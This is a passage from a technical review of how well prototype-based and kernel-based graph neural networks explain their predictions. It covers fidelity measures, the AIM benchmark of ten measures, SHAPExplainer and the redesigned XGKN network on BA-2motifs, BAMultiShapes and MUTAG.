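With PIGNN, cutting out a subgraph can change the prediction. Suppose both prototypes of class A match the same atom, with scores of 2.40 and 0.69, and the two prototypes of class B score 0.22 each. As before, each prototype counts with weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. Now suppose we keep only that atom's neighbourhood and A's scores stay the same. An atom at the edge of the cut has lost some of its neighbours, and its new embedding lies at a squared distance of 0.05 from prototype B1. Because PIGNN keeps the best match over all nodes, B1's score rises from 0.22 to 3.04. Class B now leads by 3.26 to 3.09, so the prediction changes.

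The highlighted neighbourhood accounted fully for A's scores, but Fid⁻ counts it as insufficient because of an atom environment that the cut created.

Something similar may have happened to PIGNN+P on BAMultiShapes. It classified 96% of the whole graphs correctly, but all four of its Fid values are 0.54, with standard deviations of 0.00. A network that assigned every cut-out piece to the same class would produce this pattern. If so, we can't learn anything about the explanations from these values. The random baseline doesn't solve this problem, because a random subgraph can be more or less unusual than the explanation it replaces.

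Unfamiliar inputs are a much less plausible reason for PIGNN+P's necessity score of 0.01 on BA-2motifs. Such inputs should disrupt predictions, but the model nearly always still predicted the right label after the explanations were removed from the graphs.

Gentler tests change less of the graph. Proszewska and Siddharth, for example, keep a random part of the graph outside the explanation. But the result then depends on the choice of test. Azzolin and colleagues measured sufficiency for three networks that select subgraphs, on graphs whose label depends on a motif. In one version of the test, they deleted random edges outside the explanation. In another, they also replaced everything outside it with the corresponding part of another graph. One network, GSAT, beat the second by 84 to 82 with deletions only, but lost to it by 78 to 81 when replacements were added. These gaps are at most slightly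 larger than the standard deviations, but the score of the third network, CIGA, also fell from 73 to 65.

They also show that adding irrelevant edges to an explanation doesn't lower its Fid⁺ score, because Fid⁺ removes the whole explanation at once. Their alternative deletes a fixed number of edges. If an explanation has two edges and both matter, deleting one at random always removes an edge that matters. With eight irrelevant edges added, the chance falls to 20%. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, necessity on their measure fell from 54 to 34, while a variant of Fid⁺ that deletes a random share of the explanation rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

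These weaknesses matter because researchers also use fidelity as a training target. According to *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026), most current methods optimise only for fidelity, with a limit on the size of the explanation.

### Why a small explanation can leave out the reason

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that a highlighted subgraph can give the same prediction as the whole graph and still reveal very little about the rule the network follows. The paper compares three kinds of explanation.

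- A **trivial explanation** is the smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the whole graph.
- A **prime implicant explanation** has to keep the label no matter which parts of the original graph someone adds back, and no smaller part of it may have this property.
- A **faithful explanation** is both sufficient and necessary. The score for faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is zero if random changes to the explanation never alter the label.

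Two classifiers can both accept a triangle while using different rules: one accepts a graph if it contains an edge, and the other accepts a graph if every node has an edge.

| Rule | Trivial | Prime implicant | Smallest with a faithfulness score above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph contains an edge | One edge | One edge | All three edges |
| Every node has an edge | One edge | Two edges | Two edges |

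A single edge with its two end nodes satisfies both the rule that every node has an edge and the rule that the graph contains an edge, so the trivial explanations are identical. Under the first rule, adding back the third node without its edges would change the label, so the prime implicant needs a second edge to cover that node. Under the second rule, no single edge is necessary, because the triangle still has two others without it.

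Trivial and prime implicant explanations agree if the rule only requires some pattern to be present and the graph contains it. For example, if the pattern is a nitro group, adding more of the molecule cannot remove it. The explanations can differ for other rules, such as the BAMultiShapes rule that a graph belongs to a class if it contains exactly two motifs. A graph with a house, a wheel and a grid falls outside that class. Its trivial explanation is a single node, which also doesn't contain exactly two motifs. Its prime implicant consists of all three motifs, because breaking any one of them would leave two.

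The theorem about what networks learn covers GISST, GSAT and similar networks, which extract a subgraph and classify it. It assumes perfect accuracy and an extractor that marks every edge as simply in or out. The training loss for GISST then reduces to the classification loss plus

$$\lambda\,\frac{|R|}{|E|},$$

where $|R|$ is the number of edges in the explanation and $|E|$ here is the number in the whole graph. With every label correct, only the size of the explanation is left to minimise, so the best solution is the smallest subgraph that gets the right label. The abstract of the conference version of *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* calls these "minimal explanations" and limits the claim to some popular networks.

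The theorem does not cover prototype networks. ProtGNN and PIGNN have no extractor and no penalty on explanation size. ProtGNN+ has a penalty, but only above a set size, and below that it selects subgraphs for their similarity to a prototype. The definitions still apply to any classifier, so if a prototype network follows a rule like that of BAMultiShapes, the rule is just as hard to explain with a highlighted subgraph.

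Azzolin and colleagues also repeated the comparison with random explanations on networks without prototypes. They shuffled the importance scores and divided the shuffled explanation's faithfulness by the original's. On GOODMotif, where one of three motifs decides the class, the ratio was 0.78 for GSAT and 1.00 for their own network, SMGNN. SMGNN's explanations were no more faithful than shuffled ones, even though it classified 93% of the graphs correctly and the task is well suited to explanation by highlighting a subgraph.

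For tasks that suit SMGNN less, they add a simple linear model alongside it. One task asks whether a graph has a cycle and at least two red nodes. The linear model learned to count the red nodes, leaving SMGNN to detect the cycle, and the ratio fell from 0.65 to 0.04.

### When the choice of subgraph gives away the label

An extractor processes the whole graph before it selects a part, so it can compute the label itself and encode it in the part it selects. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with graphs whose label depends on whether red or blue nodes are more common. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The extractor can highlight the violet node if blue is more common and the green node otherwise. The classifier can then predict the label from the colour of the highlighted node alone.

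Such a network always predicts correctly, and its explanations never include a red or blue node. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several networks of this kind can reach the lowest possible loss in this way. They also deliberately trained networks to give irrelevant explanations, usually with little or no drop in accuracy, to test whether the usual measures would reject those explanations.

The highlighted subgraphs often did not explain the prediction. On MUTAG, Fid⁺ rejected only about 5% of these explanations. A sufficiency test that swaps the rest of the graph rejected 99% on MUTAG, but at most 3% on the red and blue graphs. Azzolin and colleagues' new measure, which allows every kind of change outside the explanation, rejected at least 94% on MUTAG and about half on the red and blue graphs.

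None of the networks in these experiments uses prototypes. PIGNN has no selector that could pass on a label, because it takes whichever node is most similar to a prototype. PGIB is more vulnerable, because the subgraph embedding it passes to its final layer can carry information that the picture doesn't show. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained PGIB does this.

### Alternatives to cutting pieces out

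Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that an explanation can have high fidelity without identifying the real cause of a chemical property, since the network may rely on a coincidence. They use the explanations to train a new network, penalising it for relying on nodes outside them, and test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. If the explanations identify the real cause, the new network should do better than one trained without them. This method avoids judging an explanation by a single cut-out piece. They applied the method to eight post-hoc explainers, but not to prototype networks.

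Another approach changes the network so that translating a prediction into nodes involves no approximation. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, replace the usual layers with ones whose output is the input multiplied by a matrix that itself depends on the input. A prediction then splits exactly into one contribution per node and feature, at a small cost in accuracy. For a weight vector $w$ of length 1, a single unit computes

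$$f(x) = |\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\; w^\top x,$$

where $B$ sets how strongly the unit favours inputs that point in the same direction as $w$. With $B = 2$, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (1, 1)$, the output is 1.39, of which the first entry contributes 0.59 and the second 0.79.

These contributions are exact, but they don't show how much the output would change if an input were removed. Setting the second entry to zero also changes the angle between $x$ and $w$, and the output drops by 1.03, to 0.36. A chemist who wants to know what a network would predict without a nitro group has to remove the group, preferably replacing it with something that leaves a plausible molecule, and run the network again.

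## How do the two kinds of model compare on the same tests?

Neither kind of model is clearly better at explaining its predictions. Proszewska and Siddharth, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, tested ProtGNN and two kernel networks, GKNN and KerGNN, with ten measures that they call AIM. GKNN's highlighted nodes matched the known motifs best on two of three data sets, while ProtGNN's were more sufficient and necessary for its predictions. All three networks had redundant prototypes or filters, and altering these hardly changed the highlighted nodes. Some of these results may be due more to the tests than to the networks.

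The comparison also includes GIN and GAT, two standard GNNs without prototypes or filters. Post-hoc explainers supply their explanations.

### The ten measures

In AIM, an instance-level explanation is a set of highlighted nodes together with the edges between them. Several measures compare two such sets by their intersection over union, which is the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

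$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If a motif has five nodes and a network highlights three of them plus two others, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

| Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| A1: instance-level accuracy | The highlighted nodes overlap with the known motif |
| A2: model-level accuracy | Every known motif has a similar prototype or filter |
| I1: sufficiency | The network makes the same prediction from the highlighted nodes and a random half of the others |
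| I2: necessity | The network makes a different prediction from a random half of the other nodes alone |
| I3: robustness (nodes) | The same nodes stay highlighted when some features elsewhere change |
| I4: robustness (edges) | The same nodes stay highlighted when some edges elsewhere change |
| I5: consistency | Repeated runs highlight the same nodes |
| M1: correctness (nodes) | Changing the node features of the prototypes or filters changes the highlighted nodes |
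| M2: correctness (edges) | Changing the edges of the prototypes or filters changes the highlighted nodes |
| M3: redundancy | The prototypes or filters respond to different graphs |

All scores run from 0 to 1. For A2, with known motifs $E_1,\dots,E_k$ and learned prototypes or filters $H_1,\dots,H_m$, the score is

$$1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\min_{i}\ \text{GED}(H_i,E_j).$$

GED (graph edit distance) is the number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Only the closest filter to each motif counts, so a network with one good filter and fifteen meaningless ones can still get a high score.

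Papers name these measures differently. For example, *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* (Hajiramezanali, Maleki and colleagues) uses "consistency" for stability under small changes to the graph, which AIM calls "robustness".

Proszewska and Siddharth leave out sparsity, a common measure that rewards small explanations, because a small explanation may omit something important. As a result, only some of the ten measures penalise a network for highlighting too much.

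### Tracing a prediction back to the nodes

Proszewska and Siddharth designed SHAPExplainer to connect a prediction to the nodes of the input. It first computes SHAP values, which divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the classifier's inputs. It then divides each filter's SHAP value among the nodes in proportion to their responses. If $S_{vi}$ is the response of filter $i$ at node $v$, $z_i$ the filter's total over all nodes and $\phi_i$ its SHAP value, node $v$ receives the credit

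$$w_v=\sum_i \phi_i\,\frac{S_{vi}}{z_i}.$$

Suppose a graph has three nodes and the network has two filters, whose totals for the graph are $z_1$ and $z_2$. The logit of the predicted class is $z_1 - 0.5z_2$, and the average totals in the data are 3 for filter 1 and 2 for filter 2. Because the classifier is linear, a filter's SHAP value is its weight times the difference, its total minus its average total.

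| Node | Response of filter 1 | Response of filter 2 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | 2 − 0.25 = 1.75 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| c | 0 | 2 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The SHAP values are $1\times(6-3)=3$ for filter 1 and $-0.5\times(4-2)=-1$ for filter 2. Node a produced two thirds of filter 1's total, so it gets 2 of that filter's 3 points. The SHAP values add up to 2, the difference between this graph's logit (4) and the average logit (2).

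A softmax converts the credits into shares of 68% for a, 25% for b and 7% for c. SHAPExplainer then discards the least important nodes, as long as their combined share is at most $p$. With $p=0.1$ it drops only c and highlights a and b, but with $p=0.5$ it highlights only a.

The method can penalise the wrong node when a filter responds less than usual. If node a's response to filter 1 were 2 and the other nodes' responses were 0, the total would be one below average and the SHAP value would be −1. The method would assign this whole penalty to node a, although the total would have been lower without that node.

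A prototype network keeps only the best match for each prototype, so the best-matching subgraph gets the prototype's whole SHAP value. A node's credit is the sum of the values of all such subgraphs that contain it. This was slow with ProtGNN because of its subgraph sampling. On BA-2motifs, SHAPExplainer took 47 seconds for ProtGNN and 0.06 seconds for KerGNN. Proszewska and Siddharth therefore used ShapleyValueSampling for ProtGNN. This is a general post-hoc method that uses random sampling to estimate how much each part of the input contributes. As a result, the main results for ProtGNN do not directly test the subgraphs that it matches with its prototypes.

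### Accuracy and overlap with the known motifs

The table gives the share of graphs that each network classified correctly and the overlap of its highlighted nodes with the ground truth (A1).

| Network | BA-2motifs: accuracy | Overlap | BAMultiShapes: accuracy | Overlap | MUTAG: accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | 100.0% | 0.33 | 85.0% | 0.22 | 89.4% | 0.65 |
| KerGNN | 99.4% | 0.33 | 90.4% | 0.10 | 81.9% | 0.76 |
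| GKNN | 99.2% | 0.49 | 90.7% | 0.17 | 75.7% | 0.80 |
| GIN | 99.6% | 0.51 | 94.5% | 0.21 | 81.5% | 0.78 |
| GAT | 92.4% | 0.26 | 90.0% | 0.17 | 80.0% | 0.73 |

Accurate classification evidently does not guarantee that the highlighted nodes match the motif well. ProtGNN classified every graph in BA-2motifs correctly, but the nodes it highlighted overlapped with the motif less than those highlighted for GKNN or GIN. GIN has no built-in explanation, but the post-hoc explainer IntegratedGradients did as well with GIN as SHAPExplainer did with GKNN.

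The overlaps are easier to judge against the score for highlighting the whole graph. According to *Message-passing selection* (2023), each BA-2motifs graph has 20 base nodes and a five-node motif, so highlighting all 25 nodes would score 5/25, or 0.20. GAT's attention weights, which are supposed to make it interpretable, also scored 0.20 when Proszewska and Siddharth used them as the explanation. ProtGNN and KerGNN do somewhat better. A network that highlighted the motif and ten other nodes would score 0.33.

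On MUTAG, highlighting the whole molecule may score very high. In nitrobenzene, for example, the ring and the nitro group together contain all nine atoms, so with rings and nitro groups as the ground truth, highlighting everything would score 1. GNNExplainer's results also suggest that MUTAG is a weak test. This post-hoc method scored between 0.73 and 0.78 on MUTAG with every network it could be applied to, but only 0.16 to 0.26 on BA-2motifs.

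The low scores in the BAMultiShapes column may be partly due to the ground truth. According to *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025), one of the dataset's classes includes graphs with no motif, which have nothing to highlight. KerGNN's 0.10 is still poor. A house alone accounts for 5 of about 40 nodes, so highlighting every node in a graph with any motif would normally score at least 0.12.

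### A network may not use the motif

*Perturb More, Trap More* (2020) points out that a ground-truth motif need not match a network's internal logic, and such a mismatch is quite possible on BA-2motifs. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the dataset's graphs have about 25.5 edges on average, which is what we would expect if each base graph were a tree with 20 nodes and 19 edges. One more edge would attach the motif, which has five edges if it is a ring and six if it is a house. Every ring graph would then have 25 edges and every house graph 26, so a network could classify them all by counting edges, without locating the motif. A faithful explanation of that network would be the whole graph, whose overlap with the motif would be only 0.20.

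*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* also introduces a version that would block this shortcut. It removes an edge from the motif in one in three graphs and puts those graphs in a third class. A graph whose house is missing an edge then has as many edges as a graph with an intact ring, but a different label.

A possible shortcut also complicates Proszewska and Siddharth's choice of explainers. They tried several for each network and selected mainly by overlap with the ground truth, preferring the faster one when scores were close. With GKNN on BA-2motifs, SHAPExplainer scored 0.49 and ShapleyValueSampling 0.20. The higher score is a reason to prefer SHAPExplainer only if GKNN relies on the motif.

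The choice of explainer also affects ProtGNN's scores. Its overlap of 0.65 on MUTAG comes from ShapleyValueSampling. With GNNExplainer, the same network scored 0.76 on MUTAG, equal to KerGNN's result, but only 0.18 on BA-2motifs. ProtGNN's apparent weakness on MUTAG may therefore come from the explainer.

### How close are the prototypes and filters to the motifs?

For the drawn prototypes and filters, the scores (A2) are closer together.

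| Network | BA-2motifs | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| KerGNN | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| GKNN | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

GKNN's filters come closest on the two synthetic data sets, which fits the design, since its filters stay ordinary graphs throughout training.

But a score of 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds. The two motifs in BA-2motifs differ by only one edit, since a house is a five-node ring with an extra edge. A common way to rescale the edit distance is to divide it by the total number of nodes and edges in both graphs. On that scale, a chain of five nodes would score 0.95 against the ring and 0.90 against the house, averaging about 0.92. If AIM rescales the distance in a similar way, a chain that matches neither motif would score higher than every network in the table.

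Filter size may explain part of the gap, because a filter with six or more nodes can't match a five-node motif exactly, even if it contains a perfect copy of the motif.

### Why ProtGNN reached 100% here and 51% in 2023

Christiansen and colleagues measured ProtGNN's accuracy on BA-2motifs at only 51%. Zhang and colleagues reported no original figure to compare this with, because their only synthetic data set was BA-Shape, on which networks classify nodes instead of graphs.

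The two groups did not use the same data. Christiansen and colleagues included triangle counts in the node features, and a house contains a triangle while a ring does not. Their 30-node graphs average only about 29 edges (the paper's figure of 57.8 evidently counts each edge twice), so they can have few triangles outside the motif. The triangle count should therefore almost determine the label, so ProtGNN probably didn't fail for lack of information.

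A failure in training is more likely. Christiansen and colleagues report that ProtGNN tended to predict one class too often, and that its accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points over five runs. The encoder may be the cause. They describe ProtGNN as using a GCN or a GAT, and GAT can fail on BA-2motifs even without prototypes. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024), three GNNs reached 97%, 100% and 41% accuracy on this data set.

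Tuning could also have affected the results. Proszewska and Siddharth adjusted each network's settings for the best accuracy, while Christiansen and colleagues brought the original implementations into a common framework.

Since Liu and colleagues also exceeded 99%, the 51% looks like a failure of one setup. Poor classification can't explain ProtGNN's overlap of 0.33 in the AIM comparison either.

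### Sufficiency, robustness and consistency

ProtGNN did better than the kernel networks on sufficiency and necessity, which suggests that its explanations capture more of what the predictions depend on. Proszewska and Siddharth plot these results without giving the numbers and, unlike Christiansen and colleagues, don't compare the explanations with random ones.

The sufficiency scores are hard to judge because the test also keeps about half of the nodes outside the explanation. If an explanation has 10 of a graph's 25 nodes, the network receives those 10 and about half of the other 15, which is roughly 70% of the graph. A random explanation of the same size would leave just as much of the graph, and might often preserve the prediction too.

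ProtGNN was less robust to random changes outside the explanation. These changes either gave 10% of the nodes new features, or removed 10% of the edges and added a few others. Proszewska and Siddharth suspect that subgraph sampling contributes to the variation. ShapleyValueSampling may also contribute, because it is random too.

Consistency was low for all the kernel and prototype networks, especially on real data. A chemist who repeated the analysis could therefore get different highlighted atoms for the same molecule.

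In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues studied the same problem in self-interpretable networks trained from different random starting points. They attribute it to redundancy in the explanations, which arises when training does too little to keep them concise. They found the redundancy hard to eliminate, but a simple ensemble reduced its harm. AIM leaves out sparsity, so it doesn't measure this redundancy directly.

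### Redundant prototypes and filters

AIM measures redundancy between prototypes or filters instead. For each filter, it ranks all the graphs in the data set by the filter's total response. It then compares the rankings of every pair of filters, using the absolute value of Spearman's rank correlation. If $c_{ij}$ is this value for filters $i$ and $j$, the redundancy is

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}.$$

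Proszewska and Siddharth found significant redundancy, and conclude that many prototypes or filters may convey similar information.

As printed, the redundancy formula can't give a value above 0.5. Three identical filters form three pairs, each with a correlation of 1, but the formula divides their sum by six. Since AIM reports one minus the redundancy, even a completely redundant network would score 0.5. Counting every pair in both orders, or doubling the result, would correct this. The error would make all the networks look less redundant than they are, but it would not change their ranking.

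Two filters can also be highly correlated without looking alike. KerGNN and GKNN add up responses over all nodes, so two quite different filters can both give higher totals for larger molecules.

The absolute value creates another problem when there are two classes. Suppose a network has learned a perfect house filter and a perfect ring filter on BA-2motifs. Every graph contains exactly one of the motifs, so exactly one filter responds to each graph. The filters' correlation is −1, so AIM treats them as completely redundant. Either filter is enough for classification, but a reader would learn something from seeing both.

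### Changing the filters hardly changes the explanation

The most troubling result comes from M1 and M2, tests that alter the prototypes or filters of a trained network and compare its explanations before and after. M1 replaces the features of each filter node with probability 0.5. For each pair of nodes in a filter, M2 removes the edge between them, or adds one if there was none, with probability 0.5. If the filter's edges are simply present or absent, this produces a random graph that is independent of the original.

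An explanation that shows where the input matches the filters should change considerably in this test. The changes were small, which Proszewska and Siddharth take as a sign that the networks may not use their prototypes and filters as effectively as intended.

Redundancy can't explain the result, because the tests alter all the filters at once and leave no intact copy. For ProtGNN, the masking test by Liu and colleagues also suggests that individual prototypes matter little. But there are several other possible reasons for the result.

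For KerGNN, the random walk kernel may be responsible. Without node features, each response is the neighbourhood's walk count times the filter's, so with a single walk length $p$, node $v$'s share of a filter's total is

$$\frac{S_{vi}}{z_i}=\frac{w_p(G_v)\,w_p(H_i)}{\sum_u w_p(G_u)\,w_p(H_i)}=\frac{w_p(G_v)}{\sum_u w_p(G_u)}.$$

The filter cancels out, so SHAPExplainer would divide the credit among the nodes the same way for any filter with at least one edge.

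When the kernel counts walks of several lengths, the filter does not cancel exactly, but its influence can still be tiny. Suppose the kernel counts walks of lengths 0, 1 and 2, and one node's neighbourhood is a three-node path while another's is a triangle.

| Filter | Response to the path | Response to the triangle | Share of the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 243 | 447 | 65% |
| Chain of five nodes | 131 | 231 | 64% |

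Replacing a house with a chain nearly halves the responses, which could well change the prediction, but it shifts the credit by only one percentage point. The explanation could therefore stay the same even if the network relied entirely on its filters.

A stable explanation can also be correct. In BA-2motifs, a motif defines each class. If altered filters made a network mistake a house for a ring, the house's five nodes could still be the right ones to highlight, but as evidence for the wrong class.

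Large explanations also overlap by chance. Two random sets of 14 atoms from an 18-atom molecule have an average overlap of about 0.64. A comparison with randomly chosen explanations would show how much of the measured stability is due to chance.

The simplest additional check would be to replace the filters with random ones and count how many predictions change. If the network still classified 99% of the graphs correctly, its filters would not matter. If accuracy fell to chance while the highlighted nodes stayed the same, the filters would matter, but the explanation would not show how.

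### XGKN: redesigning the kernel network

Proszewska and Siddharth used these results to develop XGKN, a modified KerGNN. An experiment in their 2024 paper had already shown that the classifier and the training loss can affect what filters look like. They trained four networks on BA-2motifs, each with two five-node filters, and all four reached 98% to 100% accuracy. The filters resembled the motifs in the two networks that had both a linear classifier and the contrastive loss. The filters were less suitable when an MLP replaced the linear classifier or the contrastive loss was left out. The evidence is one picture per network, but it shows that a network can reach good accuracy without learning readable filters.

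XGKN makes four changes:

- **Walks from the centre.** KerGNN counts all shared walks in a node's neighbourhood, while XGKN counts only those that start at the node itself.
- **Normalised features.** Every feature vector has the same length, so a filter can't raise its response simply by having larger features.
- **Entropy pooling.** XGKN no longer adds up the responses of a filter. It also takes into account how they are distributed over the nodes.
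- **A simple classifier.** A single linear layer makes the prediction, after batch normalisation.

Nitrobenzene shows why it matters where walks start. Suppose the filter is oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen, the features are the plain element vectors, the kernel counts walks of length one, and each neighbourhood extends two steps. KerGNN then gives the same response of 8 to the nitrogen, both oxygens and the carbon bonded to the nitrogen, because all four neighbourhoods contain the whole nitro group. If the kernel counts only walks that start at the neighbourhood's central atom, the nitrogen gets 4, each oxygen 2 and the carbon 0, so only atoms that take part in the match get credit.

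Entropy pooling divides every response $R_{vi}$ by $\lVert R\rVert$, the overall size of all the responses, and computes for each filter

$$\sum_v \frac{R_{vi}}{\lVert R\rVert}\log\frac{R_{vi}}{\lVert R\rVert}.$$

Suppose $\lVert R\rVert$ is the sum of all responses and a filter accounts for a fifth of it. The pooled value is −0.32 if the filter's whole response is at one node and −0.78 if it is spread evenly over ten. Proszewska and Siddharth expected this pooling step, together with the normalised features, to encourage more varied filters. The step also makes the classifier's input harder to interpret than a plain sum, because one number reflects both the strength of a filter's response and its spread.

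XGKN's explanations overlapped more with the ground truth than KerGNN's did. The overlap was 0.50 compared with 0.33 on BA-2motifs, 0.31 compared with 0.10 on BAMultiShapes, and 0.80 compared with 0.76 on MUTAG. XGKN also scored better on necessity and on the agreement between filters and explanations. Its classification accuracy was slightly higher than KerGNN's on all three datasets, at 100% on BA-2motifs, 92.8% on BAMultiShapes and 84.2% on MUTAG.

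The filters improved less. Their similarity to the known motifs rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on BA-2motifs and from 0.72 to 0.78 on BAMultiShapes, but GKNN remained ahead on both, with 0.80 and 0.83. On MUTAG, the score barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.81. The quality of XGKN's filters on BA-2motifs seems to depend heavily on the run, since the score has a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with about 0.01 for the other networks. XGKN also shares KerGNN's limitation that, on graphs without node features, a filter acts only through its walk counts.

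XGKN's improved overlap does not put it ahead of an ordinary GNN in every case. On BA-2motifs, GIN reached 0.51 with IntegratedGradients, while XGKN scored only 0.10 with IntegratedGradients and 0.16 with GNNExplainer, so XGKN's result depends on using SHAPExplainer. XGKN's advantage is clearer on BAMultiShapes, where it scored 0.31 and GIN scored 0.21.

### How much depends on the threshold?

All these overlaps depend on the threshold $p$, which sets how many nodes an explanation contains. Proszewska and Siddharth tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 in each experiment and kept the one that gave the highest overlap. For data without a ground truth, they chose the value that maximised the sum of sufficiency and necessity. The reported scores are therefore the best each method achieved with a single threshold for all graphs. A chemist with new molecules and no known motif could not tune the threshold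 for overlap.

They also checked what happens when the threshold moves by 0.1 in either direction.

| Network and data set | Chosen threshold | 0.1 lower | 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| KerGNN, BA-2motifs | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| XGKN, BA-2motifs | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| KerGNN, BAMultiShapes | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| XGKN, BAMultiShapes | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| KerGNN, MUTAG | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
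| XGKN, MUTAG | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

XGKN's scores vary with the threshold, although Proszewska and Siddharth report no statistically significant differences and conclude that the scores are stable. An unpaired t-test on their printed means and standard deviations over ten splits gives a p-value below 0.01 for both the drop from 0.50 to 0.38 and the drop from 0.31 to 0.20. XGKN still beats KerGNN at all three threshold settings, so the threshold does not explain its advantage over that network. But on BAMultiShapes, a small change in the threshold removes XGKN's lead over GIN's best score of 0.21.

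Tests that need no ground truth would avoid tuning for overlap with it. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark of this kind for GNN explainers, which scores graph structure and node features separately. Such a benchmark would still have to compare each explanation with a random one of the same size to show whether the choice of nodes matters.
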